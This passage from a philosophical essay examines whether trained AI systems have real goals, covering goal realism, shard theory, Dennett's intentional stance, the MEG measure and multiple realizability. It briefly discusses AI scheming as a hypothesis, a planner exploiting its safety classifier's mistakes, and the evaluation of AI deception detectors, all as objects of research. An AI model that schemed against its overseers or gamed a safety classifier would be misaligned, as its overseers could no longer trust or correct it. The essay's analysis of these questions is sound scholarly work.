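The classifier affects only the last factor, which can't exceed 1. With 100 proposals, it can therefore make a plan at most 100 times more likely than it would be under the language model alone. A plan that the language model generates once in a million tries will be chosen at most about once in 10,000 selections, however safe the classifier rates it. This is why Belrose and Pope compare the inner objective to a Bayesian update, which adjusts existing probabilities using new evidence.

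If $N$ is enormous, the classifier matters much more. Belrose and Pope expect the system to find plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as telling staff to clean the operating theatre constantly and never operate. Even then, they don't expect it to scheme to avoid lawsuits, for example by blackmail or hacking. The classifier learned simple features that separated safe plans from risky ones in the hospital's records, and a plan full of cleaning and checking would match those features better.

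A realist can accept all of this and still say that the inner objective causes behaviour. If engineers replaced the classifier with one that estimated cost, the system would start choosing cheap plans. When $N$ is very large, "minimises the classifier's score" describes the system's choices extremely well, but "avoids lawsuits" does not, because a plan with a low score can still lead to a lawsuit. Wentworth read the example in a similar way, as a case where an internal symbol doesn't neatly correspond to anything in the world, although he expected training to push such symbols towards a rough match.

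The example also depends on the classifier scoring plans by their resemblance to past plans. PlaNet, which has one model for predicting outcomes and another for scoring them, scores a plan by where it is likely to lead. If both models stayed accurate in new situations, the objective would predict behaviour much better than it does in the hospital example. So Belrose and Pope have shown that an explicit objective isn't enough for coherent pursuit of a goal. This is a serious warning for interpretability, because a researcher could locate the classifier, correctly identify what its designers trained it to estimate, and still predict the wrong plans.

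### Flies and black dots

Belrose and Pope's remaining argument is that goals with exact contents don't exist, so training can't select them. The argument starts from a puzzle about frogs. A frog snaps at passing flies, and in its natural surroundings the small black dots it sees are often flies. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether the frog is aiming at flies or at black dots. Frogs with either aim would catch the same number of flies, so natural selection can't favour one aim over the other. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the evidence never rules out "flies or black dots". More varied surroundings would eliminate some candidates, but we could always invent others that fit equally well.

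Fodor took this to be a problem for the theory of natural selection. The philosopher Alex Rosenberg replied in 2013 that Fodor wrongly assumed the frog has a perfectly determinate goal for selection to pick out. Belrose and Pope agree. They argue that the contents of real representations are always fuzzy, because people arrive at them by abstracting from regularities in behaviour. Training only has to produce a system that behaves well in the situations it is likely to encounter, so it doesn't have to instil the exact goal "flies".

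The argument depends on which situations count as "likely to encounter". One commenter on the essay cited South Korea, where women have 0.78 children on average, even though natural selection shaped human desires through their effects on reproduction. Belrose answered that the modern world was not a relevant scenario for evolution. That may be true of evolution, but it won't reassure a developer whose network has to work in a world that changes after training. The CoinRun agent did well in every situation that its training made likely, but not when someone moved the coin.

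Rosenberg's answer refutes realists who insist on exact contents, but not those who accept approximate ones, and few scientific categories are more precise than that. Another commenter compared goals to nuclear explosions, which knock down buildings even though no minimum number of atoms has to split before something counts as an explosion. Similarly, a frog might have an internal state that responds to small, dark, moving things and triggers the tongue. An experimenter could learn a good deal about that state by showing the frog pellets and motionless flies. There might be no further fact about whether the state "really" means fly, but it would still cause the snapping.

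### Which comes first

Belrose and Pope also argue, more generally, that an agent's goal can't change unless its behaviour would change in at least one possible situation. In philosophers' terms, goals supervene on behaviour, which usually suggests that behaviour is more basic. They admit that the argument isn't conclusive. Another difficulty is that a network's behaviour supervenes on its internal states. Leaving aside random sampling, the same input can't produce a different output unless something inside the network has changed. The internal states could therefore explain both the behaviour and the goal that people infer from it.

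Wentworth made the related objection that goals can be reduced to an internal mechanism instead of to behaviour. The thermostat's set point, for example, is only the position of a dial and the parts connected to it, but that position determines when the heater comes on. Belrose and Pope define realism as treating goals as "explanatorily fundamental", which is more than a realist needs to claim. An internal state can precede behaviour and explain it without being fundamental.

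Carlsmith's response, in the discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, appeals to human planning. Carlsmith buys a plane ticket to New York because of a wish to go there, and mentally represents both that goal and how the ticket will achieve it. Carlsmith thinks goal reductionism risks leaving this out. A reductionist could reply that people often make up reasons after they have acted, and Belrose and Pope do suggest that a self-aware AI might attribute goals to itself only once the behaviour was already there. But this reply doesn't seem to work for the ticket, because the traveller thinks of New York before choosing a flight, and would have chosen a different flight after thinking of Boston.

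This is probably the best argument for realism, because it doesn't require goals to be stored in a separate part of the network or to have exact contents. It shows that some agents have goals of this kind, but not that neural networks do. Carlsmith accepts that if AI systems are goal-directed only in some weaker sense, scheming becomes a much stranger hypothesis. Evidence that some trained networks plan ahead is relevant, since a planner has to compare possible futures by some standard.

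### Many small influences

On some views, behaviour has real internal causes but no single goal behind it. The best known is shard theory, which Pope and Alex Turner set out in *The shard theory of human values* (2022). A shard is a piece of computation that past reinforcement has strengthened and that certain situations activate. In their example, a baby tastes juice, and the reward from its sweetness strengthens the computation that led the baby to reach for a juice pouch in plain view. As the child learns to plan, the same shard makes the child more likely to choose plans that end in juice, even when no juice is in sight. Other shards, formed around friends or toys, make other plans more likely, and what the child does depends on which shards are active and how strongly each one affects the choice.

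If an agent has a goal slot, editing it should redirect everything the agent does. Shard theory predicts instead that removing the child's juice shard would leave the child's interest in friends mostly unchanged. An agent made of shards might also pursue different things in different places without malfunctioning. The CoinRun agent might be a simple example, with a strong tendency to go right and the weak attraction to coins that Langosco and colleagues' results hinted at.

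Shard theory may fit any behaviour, because whatever an agent does, someone can propose another shard that was active at the time. To test the theory, researchers would have to say in advance which situations activate a shard and what it favours, and then find or disrupt it separately from the others.

Shard theory is also closer to reductionism than it first appears. Belrose and Pope describe a network as a collection of "contextually-activated heuristics" that people may or may not choose to interpret as a goal. Those heuristics are inside the network and cause its behaviour. So reductionists of this sort accept that behaviour has internal causes, but deny that any of them deserves to be called the goal. If a few of the heuristics turned out to be broad and stable, and to favour the same outcome in many situations, these reductionists and a modest realist would disagree mostly about whether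 to use the word "goal".

### What a summary can predict

Even if reductionists are right that a goal is only a summary of behaviour, it could still be very useful for predicting behaviour. An insurer, for example, can predict how many young drivers will crash next year without knowing why any of them will.

A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay offered a chess example in support of realism. When a pawn reaches the far side of the board, the player nearly always exchanges it for a queen, but very occasionally a knight is better. Suppose nobody has ever seen a particular chess program choose a knight. Its past habits give no reason to expect that it ever will, but the hypothesis that it is trying to win predicts that it will choose a knight when a knight wins the game.

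*Chess bots do not have goals* argues that such predictions hold only on the board. A chess program doesn't look for more games to win, set traps for weaker opponents or do anything about an opponent's illegal moves. Many possible goals look like "trying to win" when the program can only make legal moves, but few would still look like it in the wider world. A commenter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, disagreed that this shows a lack of goals, and said chess programs are safe because they can do so little. Both sides still agree about what the program will do. "Trying to win" is projectible to the program's next legal move, but not to whether it will seek out another game.

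The knight example also shows less about how the program works internally than it seems to. If the program handles the new position correctly, it must have learned something more general than a list of memorised positions, which counts against the crudest form of reductionism. It might have learned a representation of winning, or it might combine a few moves of lookahead with an accurate way of judging which positions are strong. The prediction succeeds either way, much as it did in Dennett's anecdote about the early queen.

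Reductionists willingly make predictions of this kind. When Matthew Barnett objected, in the discussion under the essay, that AI systems could robustly pursue goals even if no strong form of goal realism is true, Belrose replied that the essay was not meant to deny that some AI systems will be well described as having goals. Belrose and Pope also claim that reductionism makes an AI's goals easy to predict. In their view, training makes nearly all AI systems, including those that learn from reward, imitate some set of examples. If the examples show someone pursuing a goal, a system that has learned them well will usually act as though it has a similar goal.

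This method works best when the examples clearly illustrate one goal. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that training data can contain contradictory patterns, and that nobody yet knows which will dominate in unfamiliar situations. Even data without contradictions can fit more than one goal, as CoinRun's training levels did.

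## Goals as patterns that an interpreter attributes

If talk of goals is useful because it predicts behaviour, perhaps having a goal just means behaving in ways that such talk predicts. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a similar view for much of his career. He thought that people, animals and some machines really have beliefs and desires, but that an observer can establish this without finding something inside them that corresponds to each one.

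### The intentional stance

Dennett described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. In the physical stance, a spectator tracks the voltages in the computer's circuits and applies the laws of physics. In the design stance, the spectator reads the program and assumes that it works as its designers intended. In the intentional stance, the spectator ignores the circuits and the program and treats the computer as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The spectator assumes that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, then works out its best move. With a strong chess program, the intentional stance is usually the only practical option.

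Dennett held that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025, *AI Wellbeing*). Philosophers call this type of view interpretationism. It goes further than treating the stance as a useful shortcut, which many people would accept.

An obvious objection to interpretationism is that it counts too many things as having beliefs and desires. Someone could predict a thermometer's reading by supposing that it believes the room is at 20 degrees and wants to report the truth. Dennett answers, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain it, that a system has beliefs and desires only if attributing them explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. Attributing them to a thermometer explains nothing beyond what we already know from how thermometers work.

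### Real patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, asked what makes a pattern real rather than something the observer reads into the data. His example is a set of six pictures, each made of 900 dots. The same program drew them all by printing alternating blocks of ten black and ten white dots and then adding noise, which changed some dots at random. The noise ranged from 1% in the clearest picture to 50% in the least clear.

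A bit map describes one of these pictures by listing all 900 dots, at one bit each. If the noise is light, it takes fewer bits to state the rule about blocks and then list the exceptions. With an ideal code, the exceptions take about 73 bits at 1% noise, 422 at 10% and 730 at 25%. At 50% they take the full 900, so stating the rule doesn't shorten the description. According to Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Ordinary image files also compress less as noise increases. The website Geometry Matters reproduces six increasingly noisy images by Tyler Millhouse, each 65 KB before compression. The cleanest one compresses to 1 KB and the noisiest doesn't compress at all.

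Dennett applied this to objects as well as pictures. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few simple rules, and some clusters of cells, called gliders, keep their shape as they travel across the grid. The rules are defined only for cells, but describing a region as "a glider heading for the corner" takes much less space than listing every cell at every step, and lets us predict what will happen next. Dennett thought beliefs and desires were real in the same way as gliders.

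This view still limits which goals an interpreter can attribute, because whether a shorter description exists is a mathematical fact about the data. An observer who hopes to see blocks in the 50% picture can't use them to compress it. Similarly, someone who insisted that the CoinRun agent wanted to go left would have to list most of its moves as exceptions.

Dennett calls his view of beliefs "a mild and intermediate sort of realism" and compares beliefs to centres of gravity. An engineer can calculate a ship's centre of gravity and use it to predict whether the ship will capsize, but it isn't a part that anyone could remove from the ship. He also accepts that the same data can contain several real patterns. One observer may see a simple pattern with a lot of noise, while another sees a more complicated pattern with less, and both descriptions may be shorter than a bit-by-bit record of the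 data. If two such observers disagree about what somebody believes, he thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them is right, even if they predict different future behaviour.

Dennett's criterion is a good answer to the objection that goals exist only in the observer's head. It helps much less with projectibility, because compression concerns data already collected. Recordings of the CoinRun agent in its training levels would compress about equally well under "collect the coin" and "reach the end of the level". Both are therefore real patterns in those recordings, but only one continued when the coin moved. The length of a description also depends partly on the language. In a language with a short word for "grue", grue-like patterns have short descriptions. With enough data the difference in length stops mattering, but Goodman's riddle is about hypotheses that agree on all the data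 so far.

### Scoring a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a numerical measure based on Dennett's idea, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). A utility function $U$ gives each outcome a number for how good it is. MEG is how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that the system pursues a particular utility function than by guessing at random.

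The assumption can't be that the system always chooses the best option, because then a single mistake would refute it. The measure instead uses policies that optimise $U$ softly, so that better options are more likely but not certain. For a single choice $d$ in situation $s$, such a policy is

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d,\,s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d',\,s]}}$$

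The parameter $\beta$ says how reliably the policy picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it gets closer to always choosing the best. The score for a real policy $\pi$ with $n$ options uses whichever $\beta$ predicts it best:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

Take a mouse at a junction with two branches. The cheese is equally likely to be in either branch, the mouse can tell which, and over many trials it takes the cheese branch 90% of the time. Let $U$ be $+1$ for getting the cheese and $-1$ for missing it. The best-fitting $\beta$ is the one that makes the soft policy choose the cheese 90% of the time too, which is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. The score is then

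$$0.9\ln 0.9 + 0.1\ln 0.1 - \ln\tfrac{1}{2} \approx -0.325 + 0.693 \approx 0.37$$

The unit is the nat, which is like a bit but uses natural logarithms. In bits the gain is 0.53, so a record of the mouse's choices needs only 0.47 bits per choice instead of 1. This is the same saving as in Dennett's picture with 10% noise. A mouse that always took the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that took it 80% of the time would score 0.19. The gain adds up over repeated trials. After 20 trials, the cheese hypothesis typically makes the 90% mouse's choices nearly 1,600 times as likely as random guessing does.

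Now suppose that the cheese is always yellow and nothing else in the maze is. A utility function for reaching yellow things assigns every outcome the same utility as one for reaching cheese, so it predicts the same choices and also scores 0.37. More trials of the same kind cannot distinguish the two, but a trial with white cheese in one branch and yellow wax in the other could. If the mouse takes the wax 90% of the time, "seeks yellow things" again scores 0.37 nats per choice better than guessing, while "seeks cheese", with $\beta$ left at the value that fitted the earlier trials, scores 1.39 nats worse.

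The experimenter should hold $\beta$ fixed in this test, because refitting it gives $-\ln 3$, which describes a mouse that avoids cheese, and the cheese utility function scores 0.37 again. The measure scores avoiding an outcome the same way as pursuing it, although MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could make the scores negative for policies that do worse than chance.

The measure can also fail to distinguish an agent's means from its ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's choices affect some outcome only through an intermediate step, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate step as for the outcome. For example, a mouse that fetched cheese only to feed its young would score at least as high for getting the cheese as for feeding its young.

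MEG also has a weaker baseline than Dennett, since it only requires a goal to predict better than chance, whereas he required beliefs and desires to predict better than the design stance. The simple mechanical rule "turns towards the smell of cheese nine times in ten" predicts the mouse's behavior just as well as the utility function does. A high MEG score therefore shows that the mouse's choices are related to the outcome in a way that chance wouldn't explain, but not that the mouse is an agent rather than a device. The test that Langosco and colleagues used on their maze agents did include mechanical rules of this kind as alternatives.

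### Many rewards for the same behaviour

The goal that best fits a behaviour sometimes differs from the goal that produced it. MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies for a small grid with a cliff along one edge, and enlarged the target from one square to as many as four. Every policy was optimal, but the policies' scores for the actual reward fell as the target grew, because a larger target is easier to reach by accident. When an algorithm searched for the best-fitting utility function instead, the scores stayed high. The policies always went to the nearest target squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted them better than the true reward did.

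Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, has a general version of this problem. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with anything an agent could do. At the junction, doubling $U$ and halving $\beta$ gives exactly the same predictions, so an observer can't tell whether a mouse wants the cheese badly but chooses carelessly or wants it mildly and chooses carefully. Reversing the signs of both also leaves the predictions unchanged, so a mouse that hated cheese but systematically chose the worse option would look like one that loved it.

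The wax experiment suggests that choosing the environments can reduce the ambiguity. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh analysed this strategy in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They separated ambiguity that comes from watching an agent in only one environment from ambiguity that no experiment could remove, such as the scale of the reward. If an experimenter can freely choose how actions lead from one state to another, and the agent behaves optimally each time, a fairly small number of environments is enough to recover a reward over states, except for its scale and an added constant.

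This result is encouraging, but it assumes an agent that adapts perfectly to every new environment, which a trained network may not do. The CoinRun agent that got stuck jumping against the right-hand wall clearly wasn't finding the best way to get anything in that level. An algorithm that assumed the agent was acting optimally would have to infer that it valued jumping against walls.

The agent's beliefs may also be wrong. Suppose two mice both want cheese and have always found it by following its smell. An experimenter then leaves the cheese in plain view in one branch of a maze and pipes the smell down the other. A mouse that believes smell is only a sign of cheese may go to the cheese, while a mouse that believes cheese is always where the smell is may follow the smell. The mice have the same goal and had behaved identically until then. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*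 (2025), Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt derived bounds on what an agent that relies on an internal model of the world could do in a new environment, given its behaviour in familiar ones. Behaviour alone can't narrow the prediction further, because different internal models that fit all the behaviour so far can lead to different actions.

### Whether anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively

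Rajcic and Søgaard couldn't read tasks from raw network weights, and they are just as sceptical about reading goals from behaviour. One of their objections is that behaviour doesn't show how specific a goal is. A tennis player might want to win a match, to win it by a wide margin or to win it within an hour. A mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, to eat now or to keep. If a goal is a list of conditions, someone can always propose a longer list that fits the same behaviour.

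Experiments can settle many of these questions one at a time, as the wax did for colour, but not all of them. The same is true of questions about beliefs that nobody doubts people have. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of someone who arrives at the office and realises that their keycard is at home. There may be no exact answer to whether this person believes it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface, yet a colleague can still predict that they won't search the office. There is a limit to how precise such an attribution can be, but it may still be accurate enough to use.

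Rajcic and Søgaard also discuss goals that are out of reach. In a maze with no cheese, no route is better than any other, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, we again can't tell from its choices whether it wanted that outcome. MEG gives a score of zero in such cases because the system can't affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard correctly point out that zero is then also the highest possible score, so it doesn't show that the goal is absent. But MacDermott and colleagues already interpret the score as a measure of evidence, and warn that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness doesn't show that it is absent. The sensible response is to test the mouse in another maze, where its choices affect the outcome. It also helps to measure ability separately. Everitt and colleagues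 do this for language models by first estimating what a model can do, then comparing its performance with the best it could have managed.

The objection about interacting agents is more serious. If two mice are competing for one piece of cheese and the first sees the second walk away from the smell, the second may be bluffing or may just have a poor nose. To decide which, the first mouse has to model a rival that is also modelling it. Methods from game theory can solve small problems like this, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A researcher can avoid this computation by fixing one mouse's policy and treating it as part of the other's environment. The resulting score may be valid only against that opponent, which is a limitation for AI systems that will deal with people and with one another.

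From this, Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement shows only how a system relates to the framework used to model it. MacDermott and colleagues concede much of the premise. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the researcher measures its goal-directedness towards its own actions, so there is little point in scoring a language model on the text it writes. The score is misleadingly low if the researcher leaves out the outcome the policy actually pursues. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the environment. The maximum score also rises with the number of choices, so raw scores from different tasks aren't comparable.

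But the conclusion doesn't follow. A car's speed depends on a frame of reference, but everyone who uses the same frame gets the same speed. Likewise, everyone who scores the mouse at the junction by whether it gets the cheese will get 0.37. Some frameworks also do better than others. In the wax experiment, "seeks yellow things" gained 0.37 nats per choice and "seeks cheese" lost 1.39. Something about the mouse, rather than the experimenter's preferences, made one description more accurate than the other.

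It does follow that no single number captures how goal-directed a system is, and that two descriptions may sometimes predict equally well. Dennett accepted both points. Rajcic and Søgaard may not disagree strongly either, since they would keep measures of goal-directedness as tools if researchers are open about the assumptions behind them. They propose running agents in realistic simulations and recording features such as persistence, without trying to define the agents' goals. That would be useful, but it raises the problem of projectibility again, because somebody still has to decide which features of the simulated behaviour to expect in the real world.

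### Interpreting language models

Several philosophers have applied interpretationism to language models. In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman define it as the view that a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use the idea to explain how a model can make up a new name and use it to refer to something new. A system with intentions could do this, but a library can only pass on what its authors wrote.

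Some AI systems easily qualify under this definition. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss Smallville, a simulated town in which a language model decides what each resident does, using a written record of that resident's memories and goals. One resident's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. This resident met all the others, invited them and asked what activities they would like. The goal connects these conversations, which would otherwise have little in common. It was also easy to locate, but only because it was written in a file that the program fed to the language model, so finding it there is not evidence of a goal in the network itself.

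Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. They find it natural to describe coding agents in terms of beliefs and desires, because these agents divide large tasks into smaller ones, run tests and change their plans when something fails. But a user's prompt sets the agent's objective, each session starts without memory of earlier ones, and the agent's dispositions come from several stages of training and instruction that may conflict. They consider instability potentially the most serious threat to this description. If a small change in wording produces very different behaviour, it is hard to say that the model was pursuing one goal all along.

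Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. One is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so a model playing chess today wants to win and has no interest in the poetry it wrote yesterday. The other is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different outputs, and the model doesn't always say what it believes. The first reply is plausible, but accepting it means giving up on the standing values that a developer would most like to know about. The second needs independent support, since almost any output could please some user. They leave the question open and call for more research on how stable models' behaviour is.

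Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran a test of this sort for beliefs. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions, three about how likely something was and 13 about what to do. They then tried to summarise all 16 answers with one number $z$, the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, the chance of a yes had to rise with $z$ in a simple way:

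$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

Here $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The restriction is important because a sufficiently flexible formula could squeeze any behaviour at all into a single number.

This worked well for the most capable models. When Smolin and Wilder inferred $z$ from one type of answer and used it to predict the other, the predictions ranked the cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time. The predictions remained accurate in a subject area that the formula had not been fitted to, and adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve them. Weaker models were less coherent, and often acted only at a higher probability when the question presented the action as a bet, even though the payoffs were equivalent.

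This is close to a direct test of Dennett's criterion, since one number can replace 16 answers and also predict new ones. It also gives some support to the idea that each conversation is a separate agent. When two of the models reasoned about the same case several times before giving a probability, about half of the variation in their answers depended on which reasoning they happened to write.

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that language models can't be perfectly rational, because any system that chooses by predicting the next word must have intransitive preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. But the interpretationist's rationality condition requires only enough rationality for an interpreter to predict the system's behavior well, and people's preferences aren't perfectly consistent either.

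### When beliefs and drives are both unknown

Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two helps an observer work out the third. An animal's desires are usually easy to guess. If a dog whines at the door and then plays in the garden, its owner can assume that it wanted to play, and then consider what it believed. The dog may have meant to make its owner think it needed the toilet, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously no longer fooled, the simpler explanation, that it learned whining opens the door, becomes more likely.

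Researchers often know neither a language model's beliefs nor its desires, and Smith and colleagues argue that this leaves attributions "very underdetermined". Changing the prompt to test a model's beliefs may change those beliefs, or it may only start the model playing a role. In ordinary conversation, what a model says also differs little from what it does, so an observer can't catch it acting against its stated beliefs. Agents that use tools are easier to study in this respect, but their behavior has more possible explanations.

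An experimenter can avoid this problem by supplying one of the missing pieces. Smolin and Wilder specified the payoffs in many of their questions, which left mainly the beliefs to infer. Their success therefore provides little evidence about what models want when they aren't told what to want.

*Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes an attempt to do the reverse. The researchers told models that various outcomes would follow if they performed well on a task, then checked whether the quality of their work changed. The models did no better when told they would save 1,000 lives than when nothing was at stake. A commenter suggested that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake, so the result would reflect their beliefs and not their desires. The reply was that harmful outcomes in the same prompts did change the models' behaviour, and that their written reasoning rarely showed any suspicion.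 This makes the commenter's explanation less likely, but because developers train models to avoid harm, a model might react to a harmful outcome without believing it would happen. The commenter expected that examining the models' internals could settle the question.

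## The same goal realised by different mechanisms

Two systems can have the same goal but implement it with different mechanisms. Philosophers call this multiple realizability and have argued about it since the 1960s, usually with pain as the example. If it is common, a researcher could examine one network's internals and find a goal, such as saving lives, but still not know where to look for it in another network.

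### Pain and money

Hilary Putnam (1967) was attacking the theory that every type of mental state is identical to a type of brain state. For pain, such a theory needs a single physical-chemical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses are all in when they are in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. Given how much these animals' brains differ, Putnam thought the theory was almost certainly false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

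1. Physical states of different kinds can realise (that is, implement) the same kind of mental state, at least in some cases.
2. If physical states of different kinds can realise a kind of mental state, then that kind of mental state is not identical to any one of them.
3. Therefore, at least some kinds of mental state are not identical to any one kind of physical state.

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to whole sciences. One of his examples is Gresham's law in economics, which says that bad money drives out good. The law is about monetary exchanges, and people make these with strings of wampum (shell beads), with dollar bills and by signing cheques. Fodor accepts that each exchange is a physical event. But a physical description that covered all of them would have to be a long list joined by "or", which logicians call a disjunction. His argument runs as follows:

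1. A science reduces to physics only if each kind that appears in its laws corresponds, as a matter of law, to a kind in physics.
2. Very different physical events can belong to the same kind in psychology or economics, so all that corresponds to that kind in physics is a disjunction.
3. A disjunction of very different physical kinds is not itself a physical kind.
4. Therefore, psychology and economics probably don't reduce to physics.

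To support the third premise, Fodor points out that sunlight makes green plants produce carbohydrates and that friction causes heat. Both are laws, but nobody would call it a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrates or heat. He presents the second premise as a likely fact about the world, not as something he can prove.

If the same is true of neural networks, "goal" could be a good category for predicting what AI systems do, even though no feature or circuit corresponds to a given goal in all of them.

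### Jade

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepts for the sake of argument that pain is multiply realised, and uses this against Fodor. Kim compares pain to jade, which is either of two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose people examine millions of pieces of jade, find them all green, and then discover that every piece was jadeite. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite, so they haven't confirmed that jade in general is green. Kim thinks pain is similar. If sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious, that is because of how human brains are wired, and we have no reason to expect the same of Martians with different wiring.

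This creates a dilemma for Fodor, because "pain" applies to exactly the same creatures as the long disjunction of physical states that realise it. If the disjunction is too miscellaneous to appear in a law, it is hard to see how pain could appear in one. If pain can appear in laws, it is unclear why the disjunction can't, which casts doubt on Fodor's third premise. Kim thinks pain probably isn't a scientific kind, and that there can be a theory of human pain and a theory of reptile pain but no theory of pain in general.

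An obvious objection is that any kind can be split in two, as emeralds can be split into African and non-African. Kim replies that African emeralds resemble other emeralds in the ways that matter for induction, while jadeite and nephrite don't resemble each other in those ways.

Fodor had already given his main answer in the 1974 paper, where he asks why physically different things should have no projectible descriptions in common. Any two things share indefinitely many properties, and laws may depend on some of these. An economist who treated each physical form of money as a separate kind would have no general laws to state. Fodor was still defending this view in 1997, but he also asked, "So then, why is there anything except physics?" Loewer (2009) later used the question as a title. The question is awkward for Fodor because it seems a remarkable coincidence for unrelated mechanisms to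 obey the same law.

Selection at least partly explains why very different mechanisms can do the same thing in the cases of money and trained networks. People stop accepting tokens that don't work as money, and training changes weights that don't produce the rewarded behaviour. But selection only makes systems alike in the respects it acts on. Two networks that learned to pursue the same goal should make similar choices in situations like those in training. In unfamiliar situations, the differences between their mechanisms may lead them to choose differently, and Kim's worry becomes much more serious.

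Temperature and brittleness can each be realised by different mechanisms, but findings about temperature generalise better across them. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes temperature as multiply realised. In a gas, it is the average kinetic energy of the molecules. In a solid, it is a somewhat different quantity because the molecules can only vibrate in place, and even a vacuum can have a temperature. Heat still flows from hotter things to colder ones whatever they are made of, although the law connecting a gas's temperature with its pressure and volume doesn't apply to solids. The philosopher Colin Klein notes that few, if any, discoveries about brittle steel carry over to brittle glass.

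Findings about one instance of a multiply realised kind only sometimes generalise to other instances. If we know that two networks have the same goal, we might be able to predict much of what both will choose, but very little of what will happen when someone edits the tenth layer of each.

### How much difference counts

Fodor and Kim both treat multiple realization as common. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale questioned this in 1999. They argued that its defenders describe mental states coarsely, so that a human and an octopus can both count as being in pain, but describe brain states so finely that small anatomical differences make them different states. They think most of the supposed examples disappear when mental and brain states are described at the same level of detail. They also point out that neuroscientists who study vision compare brain areas across species, which relies on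 the species sharing mechanisms.

Polger and Shapiro (2016), in *The Multiple Realization Book*, propose a stricter test. Two systems must perform the same function in relevantly different ways, and those differences must contribute to the function they share. An aluminium corkscrew and a steel one of the same design fail because the metal makes no difference to how they remove corks. Rewired and ordinary ferrets also fail. Researchers redirected nerve fibres from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The rewired ferrets could still see, but not as well as ordinary ferrets, so the change in the brain had also changed the function.

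It isn't always clear how to apply this test. In a 2012 paper, Polger and Shapiro denied that camera eyes like ours and the compound eyes of insects are a case of multiple realization, but they accepted that they are in their 2016 book. *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology* adapts their test and argues that many more biological examples pass than Polger and Shapiro suggest.

Many people find multiple realization obvious because the same program can run on different computers. Polger and Shapiro (2023), in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, reply that this shows little about minds unless brains literally compute. They point out that digestion is a function from undigested food to digested food, but a stomach is not a computer. This reply doesn't apply to neural networks, which literally are computer programs.

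Shuffling the neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the positions of most of the weights in the file but not what the network computes, so it doesn't produce a new way of realising a goal. A network that plans its route to a target and one that has memorised a route for every starting point are much better candidates for different realisations of the same goal, because they reach the target by relevantly different means.

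### Learning from one implementation

Suppose multiple realization is common in neural networks. It might then seem pointless to study how any particular network works. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, argue that this confuses two kinds of autonomy:

- Ontological autonomy means that psychological kinds are not identical to any kinds at the level of implementation.
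- Methodological autonomy means that researchers can and must study the mind without studying how the brain implements it.

McGrath and Russin think multiple realisability supports the ontological claim but not the methodological one. In their view, two opposing arguments both wrongly assume that if a mental state is multiply realised, the details of one realisation are irrelevant to understanding it. In 1988, Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn dismissed neural networks as, at best, "mere" implementations from which psychologists could learn nothing. Bechtel and Mundale argued that because psychologists have learned a great deal from neuroscience, multiple realisation must be false.

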